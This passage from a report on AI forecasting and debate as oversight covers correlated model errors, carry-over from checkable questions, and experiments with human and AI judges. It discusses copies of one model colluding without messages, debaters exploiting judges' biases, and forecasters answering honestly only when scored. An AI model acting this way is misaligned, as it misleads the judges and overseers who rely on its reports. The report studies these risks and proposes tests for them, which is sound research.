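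The COVID-19 tournament shows that agreement with the other team may reveal little about accuracy. The prizes depended only on the other team's forecasts, so the actual death counts did not affect them. The median forecast was 280,000 American deaths in 2020, and the actual number was about 379,000. For 2021, the median forecast was about 110,000 deaths, with only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the count was already close to 317,000 by the end of September. These two bad misses do not prove that the forecasts were unreasonable when the teams made them.

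A shared error does less damage to C when it affects both forecasts equally. If everyone overestimates the risk by 10 percentage points both with and without the ban, the forecasts become 19.8% and 25% instead of 9.8% and 15%, and the difference is still 5.2 points. But if everyone overestimates how well the police can enforce the ban, only the forecast with the ban is wrong, and C is wrong by the same amount.

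### How often models share errors

Some evidence points to a real *b* among AI forecasters. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. On average, they overestimated the chance of "yes" by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points, respectively. If the average overestimate of 11 points applied to F, the models' consensus would be about 26% instead of 15%, and the expected loss would appear to be $52 billion instead of $30 billion.

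Spiro also reports that the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, but this figure exaggerates how many mistakes they share. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. The models' common lean towards "yes" is better evidence of shared mistakes, although these models are now old.

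Newer forecasters also give similar answers. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 113 Metaculus questions and found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made closely matching forecasts. Grok 4 differed more. It ranked only third on its own, but leaving it out of the best team of five forecasts lowered the team's score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1. But the study measured how similar the forecasts were, and good forecasters should often agree because they are right.

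Tasks with known answers allow a more direct test of shared mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For *n* judges with average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is roughly

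*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies did not help much, but adding five weaker open-weight models to a group of six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

Better models may share more of their remaining errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a corresponding figure of 87% on questions about Colombian law. In that study, a majority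 vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

Agreement can be a useful sign of truth when wrong answers tend to differ from one another. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement across different models was the best practical way to pick out correct answers on every reasoning benchmark it tested. A mathematics problem usually has many possible wrong answers, so two models that make unrelated mistakes will rarely agree. Agreement on a forecast of F is weaker evidence, because models that rely on the same few reports can easily arrive at the same wrong percentage.

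### Two copies of one model

If both debaters are copies of one model, they will almost certainly share an error whenever the model has learned something false, because they have the same weights and therefore the same background beliefs. They differ only in the side they must defend, what they have read so far and the randomness in how they generate text. Averaging their forecasts can remove some of the randomness, but it leaves *b* unchanged.

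Even a second version of a model that is trained separately may add little. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same base model and changed only the random seed, which controls chance variation in training. The two judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge was worth only 0.11 of an independent judge. Aitchison and colleagues also found that a second forecast from one model usually adds much less than a forecast from a different model of equal skill.

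A judge should therefore treat agreement between copies of the same model as little more than one opinion. Disagreement can be more informative. If two copies give 5% and 25% after reading the same evidence, the model's estimate depends on chance or on the side it has to defend.

Adding human forecasters would help if they made different mistakes from the models. Metaculus users were much more accurate than the three models in Spiro's study, with an average Brier loss of 0.084 compared with 0.161 to 0.183. But before ChatGPT's release, they erred towards "yes" or "no" on similar subjects to the models. This is weak evidence because the comparison covers only five broad subjects, but models that learn from human writing could well inherit human mistakes.

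### Private information and collusion

Rewarding agreement can also discourage forecasters from using what only they know. In Lehmann's example, two players win by writing the same label for a picture. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. In a forecast of F, a debater that found an obscure police report about a planned attack would have the same reason to ignore it.

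Karger and colleagues propose large teams whose members share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the report, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster who finds it can safely use it. But if the other team is 50 copies of one model and they all run the same searches, they will probably all find the report or all miss it, and the chance that they all miss it could stay near 90%.

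Forecasters may also cheat by agreeing on an answer in advance. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and co-authors in which people played a simple peer-prediction game many times. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more than the truth. People who received a fixed payment instead were more honest. However, the game made cheating unusually easy. Telling the truth also took no effort, so a fixed payment might work less well for hard forecasts.

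To prevent collusion, Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership secret, monitoring how forecasters reason, and comparing each forecaster with several other teams or with randomly chosen members of those teams. To discourage laziness, they suggest requiring visible contributions to team discussions and having outsiders judge the quality of the reasons. Secrecy would do little to stop copies of one model from colluding. Each copy can predict the others' answers from its own, so they could settle on a convenient number without exchanging a message.

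Rewarding debaters for agreeing would also undermine the debate, which relies on each side gaining when it exposes the other's mistakes. A better source of forecasts would be a separate panel of different models and people, each of whom gathers evidence independently and gains nothing from winning the argument. The debaters could then argue over whether the panel's agreement is good evidence. If one of them claims that eight of ten forecasts of F rely on the same insurer's report, the judge can check that this month.

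## Does success on checkable questions carry over to the rest?

Researchers can only score forecasts and debate rulings on questions that have answers. F will have no answer until 2035, and C will never have one. A judge who trusts a panel of forecasters or a debate on F because it has done well on other questions is assuming that skill at one kind of question carries over to another.

People who want the judge to ask for probabilities must assume that success on checkable questions carries over to the rest. Otherwise, a good score on last year's questions is no reason to believe a forecast for 2035. People who want the judge to rule on the argument must similarly assume that judges who pick the right side when an answer exists will also pick the better-supported side when none does. People who treat claims that cannot be checked in time as matters of judgment doubt both assumptions.

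### Four months of argument

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some of the 172 questions would be settled within a few years, while others concerned dangers to humanity over the rest of the century. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

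*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about the long-run threat from AI, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. The later adversarial collaboration on AI risk also left most of the gap in place.

Karger and colleagues think this happened because participants, rather than weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely on questions where no result would embarrass them soon. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the next few years. They also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

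A judge at this tournament would have heard well-informed people on both sides who had good reasons to argue well, and neither side conceded. Three years later, the judge could have checked which side did better, but only on the questions that had answers by then.

### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a 2025 follow-up, covers 38 questions with known outcomes. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

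| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less wrong on all four tasks. If a judge treated the four results as independent, the results would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But AI systems improved at all four tasks for much the same reasons. If the judge counted the results as a single piece of evidence, they would favour the experts' view by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

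On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress, the experts by more than the superforecasters. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. A judge could not have corrected both sets of forecasts by assuming that people generally underestimate new technology, or that they generally overestimate it.

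Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These formulas did well partly because many questions were about rare events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no sign that the median beat the trend formula.

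The Forecasting Research Institute then tested whether the most accurate participants held different views about long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The forecasters who were accurate on short-run questions gave much the same range of long-run estimates as the inaccurate ones, so a judge gains little by choosing forecasters on their short-run record. The accurate forecasters may still be better at long-range forecasting, but nobody can tell yet because the long-range answers aren't known.

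A small real link between skill and views about risk could also have gone unnoticed, because with only 38 questions, several of them related, a participant's score depends partly on luck. If a quarter of the variation in scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as only 0.15. More of the questions resolve in 2030, which should give a better measure of skill over five to eight years.

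### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

A few much older forecasts have now reached their deadlines. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and test a weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would break away.

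On each subject, the researchers compared specialists with well-educated people from other fields, and with a formula that gives every change a probability of zero. The table shows the average Brier loss (lower is better).

| Subject and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
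| Nuclear weapons: "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The nuclear specialists were better than the other forecasters at distinguishing countries that would become declared nuclear powers within 25 years from those that would not. For countries that did, the specialists' average forecast was 72%, compared with 52% for the other forecasters. For countries that did not, it was 9%, compared with 13%. The specialists on borders had no such advantage in their own subject, where errors grew about 2.5 times as fast with each extra year as they did on nuclear questions.

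Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the underlying science. Building a bomb relies on well-understood engineering principles, while political scientists know much less about what makes borders change. F involves both kinds of question. Whether a model could help someone shut down a payment system is partly an engineering question, but whether a criminal gang would try, and how governments would respond, seem closer to the questions about borders.

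F runs for nine years, so the ten-year column is the closest match, and it looks encouraging. But the researchers chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and open-weight models do not change slowly. The evidence on weapons also comes from only 15 specialists and three countries that changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues concede that a sceptic could attribute the specialists' success to easy questions in a calm period.

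The old forecasts also let us test coherence over time. If an event has the same chance *f* every year, its chance over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ. A 15% chance over nine years implies about 1.8% a year. Most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years raised that chance too little for longer periods. The nuclear specialists' forecasts came closest to the formula, although their difference from the others was not statistically significant. A judge could ask each debater for the chance of an attack next year as well as the chance by 2035. If the two do not fit the formula, the debater should explain why they expect the yearly risk to rise or fall.

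### Records built in quiet years

In 1997, the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. This is the closest of their questions to F, because it concerned a disaster with no recent precedent. The average forecasts were:

| Period | Nuclear specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

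No such attack had happened by 2022, so the specialists have the better record. But their estimates for 50 and 100 years are the same as everyone else's, so that record cannot help anyone choose between the estimates for those periods.

The specialists' lead also depends on how history turned out. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' average Brier loss would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. The specialists may just have been lucky, because even if the true risk of war were 5% a year, there would be a 28% chance of 25 years without one.

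The same problem would arise if a government chose its forecasters by their record on large cyberattacks. Most such questions will end with no attack, which improves the scores of people who gave the lowest probabilities. After a few quiet years, the top-ranked forecasters may be those who dismiss rare dangers, whether or not they understand them. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for such questions. If an attack happened, a forecaster who had said 1% would lose 4.6 points, and one who had said 15% would lose 1.9. But this larger penalty applies only after an attack, too late to prevent the harm from relying on the wrong forecasters.

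### AI forecasters

AI systems are now about as good as skilled people at short-range forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 1.25 points in the spring and 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot.

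The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes it. Good Judgment, which provides clients with forecasts by superforecasters, has not found language models to be as good as superforecasters in its own work, although it calls this a small sample. It also points out that the questions on Metaculus, the site behind Wilson's comparison, are short-term by design.

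The tournaments in Metaculus' *FutureEval* repeat every four months. In the spring season, Metaculus scored 297 questions about events between January and May 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. F runs for nine years, about 25 times as long as one season.

A tie between AI forecasters and people over four months may not hold over longer periods. In the old forecasts about nuclear weapons, specialists and others had losses of 0.02 and 0.03 at five years, but the others' loss was twice as large at ten. The five-year questions barely separated the two groups because almost nothing happened in that time. AI forecasters could be better than people at long range or much worse, and the results of a four-month tournament would look the same in either case.

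### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate with judges who started out with strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each judge saw a claim, such as one about how well homemade masks block the virus, and said whether it was true and how confident they were. The judge then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides for three rounds, or a single adviser that argued for one side and had a 50% chance of being on the wrong one. Afterwards the judge answered again.

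| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before adviser | After adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Judges were right about 10 percentage points more often after a debate than after hearing one adviser. The difference was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the difference for sceptics was not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

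Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points both for judges with mainstream beliefs and for those without them. Its advantage over a single adviser was larger for mainstream judges because the adviser made them less accurate. When they started out right and the adviser argued for the wrong answer, they stayed right only 39.5% of the time. The equal improvement from debate is encouraging for policy questions, since few judges would come to a debate about banning open-weight models without an opinion.

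Debate also improved judges' confidence ratings, but not enough to make them very useful. Their average Brier loss was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing the adviser. A judge who always reported 50% confidence would have scored 0.25.

The researchers chose claims that, unlike F, could already be checked against reliable sources. They started with claims that experts had checked against journal articles, then used GPT-4o to screen for those that reliable sources could verify and whose truth did not depend heavily on the date. From these, they selected 121 claims by hand. Debaters received relevant sources to cite, so the side with the true answer could usually point to a study that supported it. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

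On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without those instructions. Higher accuracy on settled claims is useful, but imitating a person's beliefs about cyberattacks would not give a judge new information about 2035.

### Debates about unfamiliar technology

The experiment by Carro and colleagues, mentioned at the start of this report, is a better test of questions that judges know little about. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of claims about ten scientific and technological developments, each pair with one true and one false claim. One pair about supersonic aircraft concerned US policy in the 1970s. The true claim was that the government restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research.

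Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair of claims. About half the judges held a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed, which made the false claim easier to believe. Judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards (p = .028). A single adviser did not help. Groups did better than individuals. When the researchers combined several people's rulings and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

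As a direct test of carry-over, some judges in the study read a debate about one claim and then ruled on a different claim about the same technology. For instance, after reading the debate about 1970s policy, a judge might have to say whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as judges who ruled on the claim they had read about.

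Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that the benefit carries over to related claims. The evidence is weak because 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing. The true difference between the two groups of judges could plausibly be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction. Both claims also had known answers and concerned the same technology, so they were much more alike than a claim about crashes in 2000 and one about attacks in 2035.

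In this experiment, people who had read a debate about the claim were 61.3% accurate overall and 74.0% accurate when they were at least 75% confident. A developer might therefore train only on rulings that judges are sure about. For F, though, nobody could check whether confident judges were right more often, and a debater could win by making a judge confident.

The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, its accuracy was 13.1% before the debates and 8.1% after them. People alone cannot read enough debates to train a large model, so developers would need AI judges to do most of the judging. Newer models may do better, but success with human judges does not show that debate will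 also make AI judges more accurate.

### Debates written to mislead

In the experiments on COVID-19 and unfamiliar technology, the debaters tried to win, but nobody had chosen their arguments to exploit human weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) did so in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI system accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and a judge who had not read the story decided who was guilty.

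The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways. They changed where familiar information appeared in the argument, added logical fallacies, added jargon or made the speeches longer. They rewrote the arguments against the culprit in some debates and those against the innocent suspect in others. Among 369 judges, each of whom read one debate, the changes moved rulings towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Each of the four methods had an effect of 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

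Liu and colleagues showed each candidate for their 64 rewritten debates to six language models. They kept it if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away, and otherwise generated it again. Because of this selection, the 8.6 points don't estimate how much jargon or long speeches matter in ordinary debates. But training also selects arguments, by strengthening whatever wins, so a debater trained on the rulings of AI judges might learn to make similar ones. Liu and colleagues did not test this, because they told their debaters which tricks to use.

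Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, but only 41% of the time when it spoke second. Much of this difference could be due to two harder stories rather than speaking order, because the order was the same in every debate about a given story and each order was used for only two stories.

People who cited physical evidence to explain their ruling were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for people who gave other reasons, such as a suspect's motive. This may be because careful judges are more likely to notice physical evidence. Still, the result suggests telling a judge of F to give more weight to incident records and test results than to stories about what criminals want. Such evidence can't settle F the way physical evidence can settle a detective story, because it doesn't cover the hardest part of the forecast.

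### Judging without an answer to find

In all three experiments, the claims had an accepted answer, and one side was right in every debate. The answers came from journal articles, established facts about technology or the author of a story. But in a debate about F, one side might say 15% and the other 1% when the best estimate is 8%. The judge would have to work out how much to trust each argument, and none of the experiments measured that.

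The debaters may also lack the advantage that makes debate useful. In their review of earlier experiments, Carro and colleagues note that debate helps when the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot see. Without that advantage, debate does not consistently beat a judge who answers alone, and one recent study found that it helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. AI debaters will have read far more than the judge about past cyberattacks, but nobody has been able to check whether they are also better at telling good ten-year forecasts from bad ones.

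Even some apparent successes may depend on what judges already know. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined an earlier experiment in which people seemed to supervise an AI system successfully. They concluded that people had probably answered the questions they knew and accepted the system's answers to the rest. That works only while the system is usually right about what people do not know. In their new experiments, people grew more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. These experiments did not involve debate, but a judge who researched F online could become overconfident in the same way, and would have no answer to check against later.

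There is still a reasonable case that success on checkable questions carries over. Judges in these experiments had to notice when a source did not support a claim, when a rebuttal missed the point and when one argument only repeated another. A judge of F needs all of these skills. If debate improves them, it should also improve rulings on F, even if the improvement is smaller and nobody can measure it.

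### Which parts of F have a record

It is easier to assess whether success carries over if the parts of a forecast are considered separately. Earlier, a debater calculated the 15% in F from three figures: a 25% chance that someone releases a capable open-weight model by 2030, a 45% chance of the attack if that happens, and a 5% chance if it does not.

Forecasters have answered many questions like the first one and learned the results. They underestimated AI progress in 2022, so a judge might think 25% is too low. If the right figure were 60%, the chance of the attack would be 60% × 45% + 40% × 5% = 29%, almost double the original forecast. Today's forecasters may not need this correction, because they know about the earlier mistake. But anyone can learn by 2030 whether it was needed, and related forecasts about next year's models can be scored sooner.

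No similar record exists for the 45%, which is a forecast of what would happen if criminals had a tool they have never had. Forecasters can practise on smaller attacks, which involve some of the same reasoning, such as estimating how quickly companies repair known flaws. But if the right figure were 20%, the chance of the attack would be only 25% × 20% + 75% × 5%, or just under 9%, and an excellent record on AI benchmarks would not reveal the error.

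For C, the gap is wider. Feedback on the effects of policies comes mainly from experiments like the job-training programme in California. A good record of predicting the results of such trials, which a forecaster could build, would be better evidence for C than a record on elections or oil prices. But it would still be weak evidence about how a ban works when people can download the banned product from abroad.

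Skill should therefore carry over best where forecasters reuse reasoning they have already corrected after past mistakes, and worst where new technology changes how causes produce their effects. A judge could ask both debaters to mark which figures in their forecasts belong to each group. The debaters would disagree about some figures, and especially about whether capable AI models make the next decade different in kind from the last one or only faster.

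### Honesty when nobody keeps score

A system might have the skill to forecast F and still not report its forecast honestly. Suppose a developer trains a forecaster with a proper scoring rule on questions that resolve within four months. Its answer on F will receive no score during training.

The system may learn to report its beliefs on every question. But it could also learn to report them only when its answer will be scored and to please the reader otherwise, and both habits would earn the same reward. It is easy to tell that nobody will score a question about 2035 this year. Karger and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the behaviour of the human participants in the persuasion tournament, which is that long-range questions carried less risk of embarrassment.

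A developer can test for this by giving the system questions that seem unscorable but whose answers the developer already knows. For example, the developer could show the system only news from before a certain date and ask it to forecast events several years later. If its forecasts became more extreme or more agreeable the further ahead it looked, and less accurate than its knowledge allowed, the judge would have reason to distrust its answer on F. The hard part is making the system believe that the later events have not happened yet.

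### Testing carry-over directly

A direct test would score a judge's rulings on questions that had no answer at the time of the debate. It could work as follows:

1. Choose several hundred questions with deadlines years after the debate, and include some on the effects of policies that a later experiment measured.
2. Ask the judge for a probability before the debate.
3. Let two debaters argue, using only evidence from before the debate.
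4. Ask the judge for a new probability.
5. When the answers are known, compare the judge's losses before and after the debate. Compare them also with the losses of people who read the same evidence without a debate, and with a simple extension of the trend.

One way to run the test is to hold debates on open questions now and score them once the answers are known. In the persuasion tournament, people argued about open questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored their forecasts up to three years later. This was only part of the test, because the participants argued among themselves rather than before a judge who had to choose a side. If the debaters were AI systems, they would also be obsolete by the time the results came in.

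The alternative is to replay the past. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the first three months of 2026 for AI forecasters, one day at a time. The systems made forecasts on 330 questions about events after their training data ended, using an archive of news articles that stopped at the simulated date. The researchers had to keep the systems off the live internet and store the articles themselves, because ordinary search tools did not reliably filter out later material.

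The best system, GPT-5.5, gave its highest probability to the right answer 25% of the time, which is much better than it sounds because the questions had no list of options. Several other systems scored worse than they would have by making no forecasts. Goel and colleagues also found that models sometimes treated their own earlier notes as established facts and became overconfident. Stronger models have appeared since, and repeating the exercise with them would be simple. FutureSim has no debaters or judge, but researchers could add them.

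Extending the replay from three months to nine years would be much harder. The debaters would have to be models trained only on text from before about 2017, and with less to learn from, they would probably be much weaker than the systems a government would use for F. Human judges would also know how the last nine years turned out. Researchers could avoid this second problem by choosing obscure questions. Most people have no idea what a kilogram of green hydrogen cost in 2024, for example, so they could judge a debate about it that used only evidence from 2022.

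The test would also need many questions. Suppose judges without a debate are right 60% of the time, and a debate improves this by 7 percentage points, as in the study of COVID-19 claims. Detecting the improvement would take about 375 independent rulings with a debate and 375 without one, by the same standard as in earlier examples. Questions about a single decade are not independent, because a pandemic or a sudden advance in AI affects many answers at once. If the errors on 400 questions have an average correlation of only 0.05, the questions provide about as much information as 19 independent ones. Asking both groups of judges the same questions would remove some of the effect of these correlated errors, and replaying several decades would remove more.
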